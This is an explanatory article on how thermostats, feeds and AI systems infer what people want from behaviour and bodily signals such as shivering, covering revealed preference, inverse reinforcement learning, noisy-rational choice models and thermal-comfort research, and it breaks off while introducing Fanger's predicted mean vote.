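# Inferring what people want from their behaviour and bodily signals

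## What is an inferred preference, and what does it mean to misread one?

An inferred preference is a conclusion about what a person wants, drawn from signs other than the person's instructions. Thermostats, wearables, recommendation feeds and AI assistants all use inferred preferences. A video feed may treat watching to the end as approval. A thermostat may learn a schedule from when a household turns it up. A "signal" is anything observable that a system uses as evidence of a preference or a need, such as a click, a skin temperature or a shiver.

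Suppose a sensor in a small office detects that the woman working there is shivering. She has not touched the thermostat or said anything. The program that runs the heating must either change the temperature or leave it as it is. Turning up the heat seems the obvious response and may well be the right one, but it depends on several separate inferences, and the program can get one right and the next wrong.

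### From a shiver to a need

The program might be estimating one of four things: a bodily state (she is cold), a feeling (she is uncomfortable), a preference (she would rather have a warmer room) or a need (she must get warm to avoid harm). In ordinary conversation people treat these as the same thing because they usually occur together, but inferring each one from the one before it requires an assumption.

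To infer the woman's bodily state from her shiver, the program has to assume that cold caused it, though a fever can also cause shivering. To infer her feeling from that state, it has to assume that being this cold feels bad to her now, though someone who has just finished a winter swim may be shivering and delighted.

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, so discomfort with one outcome is not enough to establish one. She may be uncomfortable and still prefer the room as it is to a warmer one, because warm rooms make her sleepy, because she pays the heating bill, or because the colleague across the desk is already sweating. To infer that she wants the room warmer, the program has to assume that no such reason outweighs her discomfort.

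A need is what a person requires for health or wellbeing, whether or not they want it. Inferring a need relies on a medical assumption about what harms people, and does not require inferring the person's feelings or preferences first. For example, a paramedic who finds a man unconscious in the snow can infer from his body temperature that he needs warmth, without knowing what temperature he usually prefers.

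An inference that depends on several assumptions can often be wrong even if each assumption is usually right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shiver means cold nine times in ten, that this kind of cold means discomfort nine times in ten, and that this discomfort comes with a wish for a warmer room nine times in ten. All three assumptions hold in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73), so at least one fails in more than a quarter of cases.

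A designer also has to decide whether the system should serve feeling, preference or need, since these can conflict. The three correspond fairly well to positions in an old philosophical dispute about what makes a life go well. The legal scholar Roy Kreitner, in *Anti-preferences* (2021), sorts the positions into three groups: pleasant states of mind, getting what one wants, and having what one should have, such as knowledge, autonomy or a long life. In his example, a diner orders chicken fricassee, but the waiter brings steak au poivre by mistake, and she enjoys it much more than she would have enjoyed the chicken. The mistake made her better off if wellbeing is pleasure, but worse off if it is strictly a matter of getting what she preferred.

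Economists overwhelmingly side with preference. Kreitner tentatively suggests that no single answer fits every setting, and that seems right for heating. Comfort is a good guide to whether an office should be at 20 or 22 degrees, but a poor guide to whether a frail man's bedroom should fall to 10 degrees because he does not mind the cold.

### Three ways to misread the shiver

Much software that learns from behaviour assumes that people tend to do what they prefer. The assumption is reasonable, since a man who sleeps with the window open in January probably does like the cold. But a program that relies on it can mistake a reflex for a choice. If a woman sits shivering day after day within reach of the thermostat, the program can wrongly infer that she likes the cold and turn the heating down. Shivering is a reflex, a bodily response that a person does not choose for its results. Her muscles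 contract and give off heat whether she would like them to or not. She did not pick shivering over some alternative, so it cannot show how she ranks the alternatives.

Her staying in the room is harder to interpret. She could do otherwise, but she may have a deadline or think that the thermostat is off limits. Plenty of behaviour also falls somewhere between reflex and choice, like hugging oneself for warmth or pulling up a blanket while half asleep. The inference therefore depends heavily on what the designer assumes about how the behaviour came about. The same sensor data are a reason to turn the heating up if the shiver is a reflex, and to turn it down if the shiver is a choice.

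The program may also be right that the woman in the office is uncomfortable but wrong about the cause or the remedy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to generate warmth, build a shelter or create a sculpture. The person ranks the results and values the wood as a way of getting them. Similarly, the woman may want to stop being cold. A warmer room, a jumper, a closed window and a cup of tea could all help, but she may like some of these much more than others. If the cause is a draught on her neck, raising the temperature by two degrees won't stop the draught. Errors like this are hard to catch because the program is partly right, and she may even stop shivering.

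The remaining mistake is to assume that nothing is wrong because no signal was detected. For example, a program might record that a person is comfortable because its sensor detects no shivering. But the lack of a signal is good evidence only if the sensor would have detected one had the person been uncomfortable. People can feel chilly well before they shiver, a blanket can hide a shiver from a camera, and a room that is too hot will not make anyone shiver.

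Slow change makes this worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Warren Quinn in which a man carries an implanted medical device with 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may stay put or go up one setting, but he can never go back. Each step up adds a negligible amount of pain and earns him $10,000. He may eventually reach a setting so painful that he would gladly give up the fortune to return to 0.

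Suppose an energy-saving program cools the office by a tenth of a degree every working day and waits for a complaint (the numbers are again invented). No single day's change is enough to make the woman get up. After 60 working days the room is six degrees colder, and the program may have recorded her as content on every one of them.

### Revealed and stated preference

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. Economists developed this method of inference for shoppers, and treating a shiver as a choice misapplies it. A stated preference is one that the person reports in words, a rating or a setting. A woman who tells a survey that she likes cool rooms has stated a preference. If she then always takes the desk beside the radiator, her behaviour suggests a different one. The difference is usually clear, but it blurs a little at the thermostat,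 where the number on the dial is a statement and getting up to change it is behaviour.

In the 1870s, economists explained what people buy in terms of utility, meaning feelings of pleasure and pain. By the 1930s, according to D. Wade Hands's *The Road to Rationalization*, they were replacing those feelings with bare rankings of better and worse. The economist Paul Samuelson thought they had not gone far enough. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), he pointed out that the criticism of utility had a further consequence that the critics had missed. If nobody can know utility by introspection, many will also doubt that anyone can know by introspection which trade-offs leave a shopper indifferent. He complained that even the most modern work contained "vestigial traces of the utility concept". According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's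 choices whether a change in prices had left her better off.

The core of the method is a consistency rule that economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person chooses A when B is available, she will choose B only when A is not available. In symbols, C(S) is the one option she chooses from a set S. If C(S) = A and S also contains B, then C(T) ≠ B for every set T that contains A. For example, suppose two desks in the office are free, one by the radiator and one by the window. If the woman takes the window desk, she reveals a preference for it, and under the rule she will not take the radiator desk tomorrow while the window desk is still free.

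This rule does not refer to her mind. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that older theories begin with preference and derive choice from it, while revealed preference theory begins with choice and treats the preference ordering as a formal representation of it. On the strictest reading, "she prefers the window desk" only describes a pattern in where she sits. Not every economist who uses the term "revealed preference" means it this strictly. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes a broad programme that contains several sharply different theories.

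To make people comfortable or give them what they want, designers of thermostats and feeds usually have to treat choices as evidence of something behind those choices, which is what Samuelson was trying to avoid.

This makes them vulnerable to an objection from the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*. People act from duty and other commitments as well as from liking, so a choice need not show what the chooser would most enjoy or what would be best for her. In Sen's best-known illustration, from his later work, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when two are left. Under the rule of consistency, her choices are inconsistent, because she chose nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing. Yet anyone at the table can see that she likes apples and is too polite to take the last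 one.

Choices also depend on beliefs and constraints. Kreitner calls beliefs the "necessary connective tissue" between preferences and choices, since people choose among the alternatives they think they have. The woman in the office may take the window desk because she wrongly believes that the radiator is off. She may be leaving the warm seat to a colleague with a bad back, or the colleague may already be sitting in it. An observer who sees only where she sits cannot distinguish any of these explanations from a fondness for the cold.

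Revealed preference still has defenders. Cyril Hédoin's *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-Samuelsonian critique'* assesses one school's argument that Sen's criticism does not damage the theory, because the theory does not assume that motives are absent. That may be good enough for an economist predicting how apple sales respond to price, but it doesn't much help the heating program, which has to act on the woman's behalf. The right action depends on whether she sits by the window because she likes it or out of kindness.

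### Why systems infer at all

Because inference can go wrong in so many ways, asking people what they want is often better, but answering questions is tiring, while being watched takes no effort. A program that asked the woman about the temperature every quarter of an hour would ask 32 questions in an eight-hour day, and more if it also asked about the lighting and the noise. She would probably switch it off by lunchtime.

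Some wants are also hard to put into words. A person may know that a room feels wrong without knowing whether the cause is the draught, the damp or the light. Sometimes she has no ranking to report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who knows which of five options she likes best does not have to make up her mind about the other four. If she is asked to rank them anyway, she may invent an answer. In some such cases, a little thought or information would supply the missing ranking. In others, it could lead to any of several rankings, or the options may differ so much that she cannot weigh them against each other. Observing her behaviour does not solve this problem, because it cannot reveal a ranking that does not exist.

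Kreitner gives two main reasons for economists' attachment to preferences. One is respect, since relying on preferences leaves each person's idea of the good life to that person. The other is practical, since choices, unlike feelings, can be observed. Both reasons also support a thermostat that follows what a household does instead of an engineer's chart of ideal temperatures, but only to the extent that the household's behaviour expresses what its members want.

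Infants and people who are asleep or under anaesthetic cannot say what they want, and many people with advanced dementia cannot do so reliably. They may still have preferences, just as someone with a lottery ticket prefers winning to losing but cannot choose the result. A nurse who sees such a patient shiver has little other evidence of what the patient wants. If the nurse assumes the patient is cold when the patient is actually too hot, the mistake may last a long time because the patient cannot correct it.

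## How does a system work out what people want from what they do?

A program that cannot ask people what they want has to infer it from what they do. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes two kinds of model. A forward model predicts what a person will do from their beliefs and goals. An inverse model infers the beliefs and goals from what the person did. Inverse models usually contain a forward model, because a program can't judge whether an unheated room is a sign that someone likes the cold without predicting how people who like the cold behave.

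In AI, the standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which means estimating a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function is a numerical description of how much someone values each outcome. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and a program learns by trial and error to score well on it. This suits chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but nobody knows how to write down a good score for scrambling an egg. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the inverse method to a paper that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. Its basic steps are:

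1. List the reward functions that the person might have, and give each a starting probability.
2. For each reward function, work out how likely someone who had it would be to take each available action.
3. Compare these predictions with what the person actually did.
4. Raise the probability of the reward functions that made the behaviour likely, and lower the others.

The last step uses Bayes' rule. If R is a reward function and a is the observed action, then P(R | a) is proportional to P(a | R) × P(R). The new probability of a reward function depends on how well it predicted the action and how plausible it was beforehand.

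Real systems usually describe a reward function as a set of weights, on warmth, cost and noise for instance, and search for the weights that best explain the behaviour, rather than listing reward functions one by one. The search can take a lot of computing, because actions have later consequences and the program has to work out a sensible plan under each set of weights it tries. Even so, the method can work on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off things like traffic, distance, hills and scenery. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality. Routes are a favourable case, because travellers usually have several ways to go and know about some of them.

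### The noisy-rational formula

The second step requires a human model, which is a system's assumption about how a person's preferences produce their behaviour. The simplest human model is that people always do what best satisfies their preferences. Under that model, if a man who likes warmth forgets to turn on the heating once, the system would wrongly infer that he doesn't like warmth.

Most designers therefore use a noisy-rational model, which assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. If U(a) is the value of option a to the person, the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(βU(a)). To turn this into a probability, the program divides by the total for all the options:

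P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)), where the sum runs over every available option b.

The number β (beta) represents how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two options, only the difference in value matters, and when β is above 0, the person makes small mistakes more often than large ones. If β is 2, the person picks the better option 55% of the time when it is better by 0.1, 88% when it is better by 1, and more than 99% when it is better by 3.

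The formula has two quite different justifications. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one, deriving the formula from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. If all we know about a person is how far her choices fall short of the best option on average, many patterns of choice are possible. The formula gives the one that assumes nothing further about her.

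Economists who study choice, by contrast, often assume that the person makes no mistakes. As Rawat and Rust explain, she picks the best option every time, but the observer can't see some of her reasons, so her choices look random. If these hidden reasons follow a certain bell-like distribution, the result is the same formula. The formula gives the same probability whether a choice is a mistake or has a hidden reason, but the difference matters to a program that is trying to help. If a woman who usually likes a cool office turns up the heating one afternoon, it may be a slip, or she may have just come in from the rain.

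Choosing β is also difficult because the formula contains only the product of β and U. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every value, so a careful person with a mild preference can behave exactly like a careless person with a strong one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that assuming the wrong amount of randomness only rescales the inferred reward. The program can still identify which option she likes better, but if it has to weigh her comfort against a colleague's, her preference will count for too much or too little.

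If the program has already fixed the possible values of U, a wrong β instead makes it too confident or too cautious in its conclusions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in gridworlds, which are simple worlds made of squares, with simulated people whose behaviour ranged from random to optimal. The program tried four values of β on each of them. Slightly underestimating how rational the person was appeared to be better than overestimating it. This makes sense because a program that overestimates β gives too much weight to the person's mistakes as evidence of what they want. However, simulated people in a gridworld are very different from real people in an office.

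A single β may be too crude. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary between human judgements, so that those likely to be biased count for less. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own β, to reflect what the person was paying attention to. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry a cup may watch the cup closely and forget about the laptop underneath it. Her demonstration is then poor evidence of what she wants regarding the laptop, even though it is good evidence of how she wants the cup held.

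### A cold room and a fuel bill

Here is a worked example with invented numbers. A man who lives alone leaves the heating off for the evening when his flat is at 17°C. The program compares two hypotheses, that he likes it cool and that he likes it warm. If he likes it cool, "off" is worth 1 to him and "on" is worth 0. If he likes it warm, the values are reversed. The program starts with even odds and uses a β of 2.

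A man who likes it cool would leave the heating off with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%. A man who likes it warm would leave it off about 12% of the time. After one evening with the heating off, the probability that he likes it cool is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), which is 88%. If he leaves it off again the next evening, the probability rises to 98%.

Suppose the second hypothesis is that he likes warmth but worries about the fuel bill, and that the cost of the heating exactly cancels its benefit to him. Both options are then worth the same to him, so he would leave the heating off half the time. The first hypothesis, that he likes it cool, is unchanged. After one evening with the heating off, its probability is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or 64%. After two, it is 76%.

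| Evenings with the heating off | Program that ignores the bill | Program that allows for the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 64% |
| 2 | 98% | 76% |

Both programs observed the same behaviour from the same man. If he does like warmth, the program that ignored the bill wrongly inferred that he dislikes it, when he was trying to save money. After two evenings, it gave that wrong conclusion a probability close to 100%.

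More evenings would help the program that allows for the bill, but only because of the numbers chosen here. A man torn between warmth and the bill would turn the heating on about half the time, so ten evenings in a row with it off would push the probability that the man being observed likes it cool above 99%. But if the bill bothered the torn man twice as much, he would leave the heating off 88% of the time, the same as a man who likes it cool, and the program would stay at even odds however many evenings it observed.

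The mistake matters when circumstances change. If the man moves to a flat where the rent includes heating, a program that has learned "likes it cool" will keep him cold for no reason. Economists face the same problem when they predict the effects of a new tax. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly changed, so economists could not predict the effect of a lower one from past behaviour under other rates, and neither could a program that simply copied Danish drivers. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners wanted, separately from what the tax made them do, and then simulated other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most people better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

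*Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (2015) applied similar reasoning to a real thermostat in one building, where occupants could change the temperature through a web application. It estimated how they traded comfort against energy when they set the air conditioning. The estimate rests on the assumption that they were making this trade-off. People in a shared building seldom pay for the cooling, so some of them may have been thinking about their colleagues instead.

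Price changes can help a system distinguish a person's concern about cost from their taste. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) simulated one occupant who cares only about the cost of heating and another who cares only about comfort. The price of heating in the simulation can vary over the day, so the first occupant would want less heating when it is expensive, while the price would not affect what the second wants. A program could not observe this difference in a home with a flat tariff.

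### One formula for many kinds of behaviour

People show what they want in many ways besides running the heating themselves. They answer questions, adjust a dial, or switch a machine off in annoyance. Jeon, Milli and Dragan argue that designers can treat all of these as noisy-rational choices, as long as they specify two things. One is the set of options the person was choosing from. The other is what each option means for the system's behaviour, which they call the "grounding". Applied to an automatic heating program, their approach looks like this:

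| What she does | What she could have done instead | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: picks yesterday's 19°C over today's 21°C | Picked 21°C | She values 19°C more |
| Demonstration: runs the heating herself for a week | Followed any other schedule | Her schedule is among the best for her |
| Correction: turns the dial from 19°C to 20°C | Turned it by another amount | The corrected schedule is better than other corrections would have been |
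| Off switch: stops the program | Let it carry on | No further changes are better than what the program was about to do |

In each case, the program puts the options into the noisy-rational formula and updates its probabilities as before. It can also combine different kinds of behaviour by multiplying their probabilities, provided that the behaviours are independent of each other once the reward function is known.

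Grounding takes some thought because a brief action can express a preference about a longer stretch of behaviour. When a person pushes a robot's arm away from a table, she touches it at one moment, but she probably doesn't want it to swerve and then return to its old path. One method therefore computes a smooth new path through the point she pushed it to, and treats her as having chosen the whole path. Similarly, if she turns up a thermostat at seven o'clock, she might want more warmth for an hour, for the evening, or every evening from now on, and the designer has to decide which to assume.

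A system can also interpret an instruction by considering what the person could have said instead. If someone tells a robot "Do not go into the water", the robot could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so, so the instruction is evidence that they want it to go somewhere.

Jeon and colleagues also used simulations to test which kind of evidence a program should ask for. They let a program request demonstrations, comparisons or a mixture of the two, and averaged the results over 50 reward functions. Demonstrations were most useful early, when the program knew little, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. A heating program might likewise learn a rough schedule by letting a household run the heating for a week, and then ask whether 19 or 20 degrees is better.

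The weakness of this method is that it depends on a correct list of the person's options. The program sets the options in a comparison but has to guess them in a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the estimate worse. Suppose the boiler in the man's flat is broken. He would leave the heating off every evening whether or not he liked warmth, so his behaviour is no evidence of what he likes. A program that wrongly assumes he could have turned the heating on will still calculate a 98% probability after two evenings that he likes the cold. Treating a shiver as a choice is an extreme form of this error, because shivering is involuntary.

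### What a room can reveal about its owner

A program may be able to infer what people want without watching them act. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that people have usually arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is unbroken although Alice has been walking around the room for some time. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she wants it intact.

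Their method is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. For each reward function Alice might have, the program considers what she could have done before the robot arrived and how likely those actions were to leave the room as it is now. It adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that lead to the room's present state, then looks for the reward function that makes this total largest.

*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains that the informative features of a room are those that took effort. A vase gathers dust almost regardless of what the occupant wants, so the dust reveals little about their preferences. A thermostat set to 17°C may also reveal little, because that could be the factory setting. A draught excluder along the bottom of the door is much better evidence, because somebody had to buy it and put it there.

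Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the method in a few small gridworlds. They compared it with a robot that only followed its instructions and with two that avoided side effects, one by penalising any change and the other by penalising changes that closed off future possibilities. Both cautious robots spared the vase. But when the room contained a basket with two apples and the robots had no instructions, only the robot using the new method picked more apples. In another test, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was still running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and used the remaining battery to keep it going.

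The method failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken. She had little chance to break it, so the intact vase was no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot walked straight through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she might have broken the vase. The result also depended on how long the program assumed she had been there. Picking two apples suggests that someone wants apples if it took a few minutes, but that she hardly cares if it took a whole day.

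These worlds were tiny, and the program was given an exact model of how they worked and a list of the features that might matter. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, removed some of these restrictions by training neural networks to work backwards from the present. Their program learned to reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot performing it. A real living room is harder to interpret, because several people may have arranged it, including some who no longer live there.

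A room can also be in a state that nobody wanted. If Alice's room is a mess, the method may infer that she doesn't value tidiness, even when she asks the robot to tidy up. In the experiments, the robot added the inferred reward to the instructed one, with a weight to balance them. Shah and Krasheninnikov say that the robot would ideally detect the conflict and ask her about it.

### Ignorance and temptation

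People often repeat the same mistakes, so random noise describes many human mistakes poorly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A noisy-rational program would infer that he prefers smoking, because random slips would be unlikely to make him smoke every day. It could predict his behaviour very well and still be wrong about what he values.

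They therefore built two common kinds of error into the human model. One is false belief. In the heating example, the man may think an evening's heating costs £10 when it costs £2. He then behaves just as he would if the price really were £10, but the best way to help him is to tell him the price. A program can consider this possibility only if its hypotheses include "likes warmth but is wrong about the cost".

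The other is inconsistency over time. In their model, a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how impatient the person is. If k is 1 and the delay is measured in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2, and $110 in 31 days about 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

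Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a walk to lunch. One person sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. They call her "Naive" because she didn't foresee the temptation. A "Sophisticated" person with the same tastes takes a longer route to avoid the shop. From the naive person's path, their program infers that either her choices are very random, or she values the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them when she reaches the shop.

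They then showed the program three trips by the same person, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, despite the extra visit to the donut shop, because the trip to the café looked like a deliberate detour to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% agreed.

That is weak support, because the margin of error on the 54% was seven points either way, so the people may have been evenly split. Even clear agreement would not show that the program was right, since the walker was invented and people can misjudge each other. Evans and colleagues themselves call for better standards than human judgement. In their other experiments, people's explanations depended on what they already knew about the walker. When they had seen the walker choose the café twice, they rated temptation as the best explanation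 for the donuts. Without that history, they more often suggested that the walker liked that donut shop or didn't know about a closer one.

People also don't always know what they like. A tenant in her first winter in a new flat may try several temperatures before she finds one she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person whose estimate of her own preferences becomes more accurate over time. A program that uses such a model can reasonably give more weight to the tenant's choices in February than to her choices in November.

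Designers can try to learn the human model from data instead of adding errors to it by hand. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition to predict how people choose between gambles, in which models built by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning. The competitors had only 90 pairs of gambles to learn from. A neural network trained on more than 10,000 pairs later beat every existing theory, although a mixture of the classic theories eventually matched it and needed less data to predict well.

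Better predictions do not, however, separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. A neural network might predict every cigarette the smoker lights without showing whether he wants to smoke. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that observing people cannot reveal both their preferences and how rational they are unless the observer also makes assumptions about values, such as whether the smoker's wish to quit should count for more than his next cigarette.

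## What does shivering show about comfort?

Unlike lighting a cigarette, shivering is involuntary, so a program can learn from a shiver only if its designer knows what causes shivering.

### How shivering makes heat

When an arm bends, one muscle contracts while the opposite muscle relaxes. In shivering, fibres in both muscles contract out of time with each other, so the arm shakes in place. *Reliability and validity of methods in the assessment of cold-induced shivering thermogenesis* explains that this shaking serves only to produce heat and does very little physical work. The heat comes from ATP, the molecule that powers muscle. *Sex differences in thermoregulation in mammals* describes how the part of ATP's energy that a muscle cell does not turn into movement warms the body.

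The brain triggers shivering. According to *Skeletal Muscle Uncoupling Proteins in Mice Models of Obesity*, an area of the hypothalamus receives signals from temperature sensors in the skin, near the internal organs, and in the spinal cord and brain. Physiologists have not fully worked out the rest of the circuit, but they think that cooling of the skin mostly drives mild shivering that comes and goes, and that continuous, intense shivering sets in when the body's core cools too. So the woman in the office may be shivering a little because her skin is cold, while her core temperature has hardly changed.

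*A theory of social thermoregulation in human primates* instead describes shivering as in many ways the body's last resort. Shivering starts at a lower temperature than any other known defence against cold and uses a lot of energy, and the core has probably cooled noticeably by then. The two accounts also differ on how much heat production increases, with one giving two to three times the resting rate and the other up to six times at the peak. They may differ partly because they describe different stages of shivering. If shivering does start late, a person can be cold for a long time before a sensor detects any shaking.

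Skin and core temperature also interact to determine when people shiver. *Influence of ageing on human body blood flow and heat transfer* simulates the body on a computer, and in this simulation nobody shivers while their core is above 37.1°C. At a core temperature of 35.8°C, shivering starts when the skin drops below 35.5°C. If the core is warmer, the skin must be much colder before shivering starts. One person may therefore shiver while another whose wristband shows the same skin temperature does not.

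### Shaking without cold, and cold without shaking

The 37.1°C rule doesn't hold during a rising fever. *Vitality in Newborn Farm Animals*, a veterinary review, lists both fever and cold weather as triggers for shivering, and the same is true in people. During a fever the brain raises the body's target temperature, so a woman whose core is already at 38°C can feel freezing and shiver until she reaches 39°C. She would want another blanket even though her body is not short of heat. A program would be right to infer from her shivering that she feels cold, but not that she is losing heat.

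People tremble when they are frightened or in severe pain. Physiologists usually define shivering as a response to cold, so they would not count this trembling as shivering. A camera or a wristband registers shaking in either case, and telling fear from cold would take a further inference about emotion. Patients waking from a general anaesthetic often shake too. Many have lost heat in the operating theatre, but some shake even though they are warm.

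Some people are cold because they want to be, such as a winter swimmer who comes out of the water shivering and delighted. Her shivering may still be quite good evidence that she would now like a hot drink, since she only wanted to be cold for a ten-minute swim.

Older people present the opposite problem. According to the simulation study, they produce less heat by shivering. They may also notice cold less, so a man of 85 can sit quietly in a room at 14°C while his core temperature falls, hardly shivering and not complaining. The room temperature is then better evidence of what he needs than anything he does. Vulnerable people do sometimes complain, however. CEE's *Temperatures and thermal comfort*, a summary of research on English homes, reports modest evidence that they are more likely than others to experience discomfort.

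### The same shiver in two buildings

Cold people do not always shiver and warm people sometimes do, so the chance that a shivering person is cold depends on how many people nearby are cold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of cold people and 2% of everyone else are shivering at a given moment. If 10% of the people in a building are cold, about 63% of those shivering are cold. In a better heated building where only 2% are cold, the figure falls to about 23%.

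| For every 10,000 people | 10% are cold | 2% are cold |
|---|---|---|
| Cold people | 1,000 | 200 |
| Cold people who shiver | 300 | 60 |
| Other people who shiver | 180 | 196 |
| Chance that a shivering person is cold | 300 / 480 = 62.5% | 60 / 256 ≈ 23% |

In the second building, most people who shiver are not cold, although a cold person is 15 times as likely to shiver as anyone else. Only 2% of the people who are not cold shiver, but there are so many of them that this 2% outnumbers the cold people who shiver.

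This is Bayes' rule again, which is easiest to use with odds. A shiver multiplies the odds that someone is cold by 0.30 / 0.02, which is 15. The odds rise from 1:9 to 15:9 in the first building and from 1:49 to 15:49 in the second. At a bus stop in January where half the people are cold, they rise from 1:1 to 15:1, or about 94%.

The factor of 15 also varies by setting. On a ward where patients are waking from anaesthetics, perhaps 20% of those who are warm enough also shake, so a shiver multiplies the odds that a patient is cold by only 1.5. If 10% of the patients are cold, a shaking patient has about a 14% chance of being one of them. A program that used the 2% measured in an office would greatly overestimate that chance.

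A second shiver adds almost no evidence when it has the same cause as the first. A woman with a fever, for example, may shiver all afternoon. If two shivers were independent, they would multiply the odds by 225 and raise the probability for someone in the better heated building from 2% to 82%.

The program learns little from seeing that a person is not shivering. In the first building, 700 of the 1,000 cold people are not shivering, and neither are 8,820 of the others. The chance that someone who is not shivering is cold is therefore 700 / 9,520, or 7.4%, down from 10% before the program looked.

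Whether a 23% chance is enough to turn up the heating depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Even if we were certain that someone is cold, we would not know whether they are comfortable.

### What counts as comfortable

ASHRAE's *Thermal Comfort*, a guide from the American engineering society whose standards many building designers follow, treats comfort as a subjective "condition of mind" and notes that people do not always experience heat and cold the same way. A thermometer therefore cannot measure comfort directly. *Non-invasive thermal comfort perception based on subtleness magnification and deep learning* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the society's standard calls for conditions that satisfy at least 80% of occupants, so a building can meet it even if one person in five is dissatisfied.

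Researchers learn about comfort by asking people to vote, and the answer depends on the question. A sensation vote records how warm or cold someone feels, usually on a seven-step scale from "cold" through "neutral" to "hot". A preference vote records whether they would like to be warmer, cooler or the same, and an acceptability vote records whether they find the conditions acceptable. The woman in the office might vote "slightly cool", "no change" and "acceptable", while her colleague might vote "neutral", "cooler" and "acceptable". A program that had only their sensation votes would warm her up and leave him alone, which is not what either of them would prefer.

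Much research has used the sensation vote alone and assumed that people want to feel neutral. Humphreys and Hancock (2007), in *Do people like to feel 'neutral'?*, tested this assumption by asking people at university lectures and in their homes how they felt and how they would have liked to feel. In 57% of 868 comparisons, people wanted to feel something other than neutral. The same person did not always want to feel equally warm, and some people consistently wanted to be warmer than others did.

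The 57% figure is uncertain, because a conference version of the work, *Do People Like to Feel 'Neutral'?* (2006), gives 48% for the same number of comparisons. "About half" is a safer summary. In *Does a neutral thermal sensation determine thermal comfort?*, 36% of occupants likewise did not want to feel neutral, and people wanted different sensations at different times of day. *Do people like to feel "neutral"?*, another analysis with almost the same title as Humphreys and Hancock's, drew on two large databases and found that many people who wanted no change were not feeling neutral. When it was hot outdoors, they tended to like feeling about a third of a scale step cooler than neutral.

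A third of a step is a small shift on average, so a program that aimed for neutral would be nearly right for a large group, but it could be wrong every day for one person. Someone who likes to feel slightly cool would vote "slightly cool" whenever the room was right, and the program would keep warming it.

Votes can also hide how much people differ. Ju, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Local Heating Neutralizing Individual, Spatial and Temporal Thermo-Physiological Variances*, put ten healthy young men in a chamber at about −15°C, in winter clothes with a heated garment underneath. Each man could set the heating separately for nine parts of his body, such as his chest, back and thighs. Comfort improved by about a step and a half. The men chose very different amounts of heat, but their votes were similar because each had adjusted the garment until it suited him. Had the experimenters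 given them all the same heating, these differences would have shown up as discomfort in the votes instead of in the settings.

### From the average person to one person

The older way to predict comfort uses a formula that doesn't require measuring anyone's body. Around 1970 the Danish researcher Ole Fanger had students sit in a climate chamber and rate how warm they felt from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). He varied the air temperature, the heat radiating from the surroundings, the humidity, the air speed, and the students' clothing and activity. His formula, the predicted mean vote (PMV), uses these six quantities to predict the average rating of a large group.

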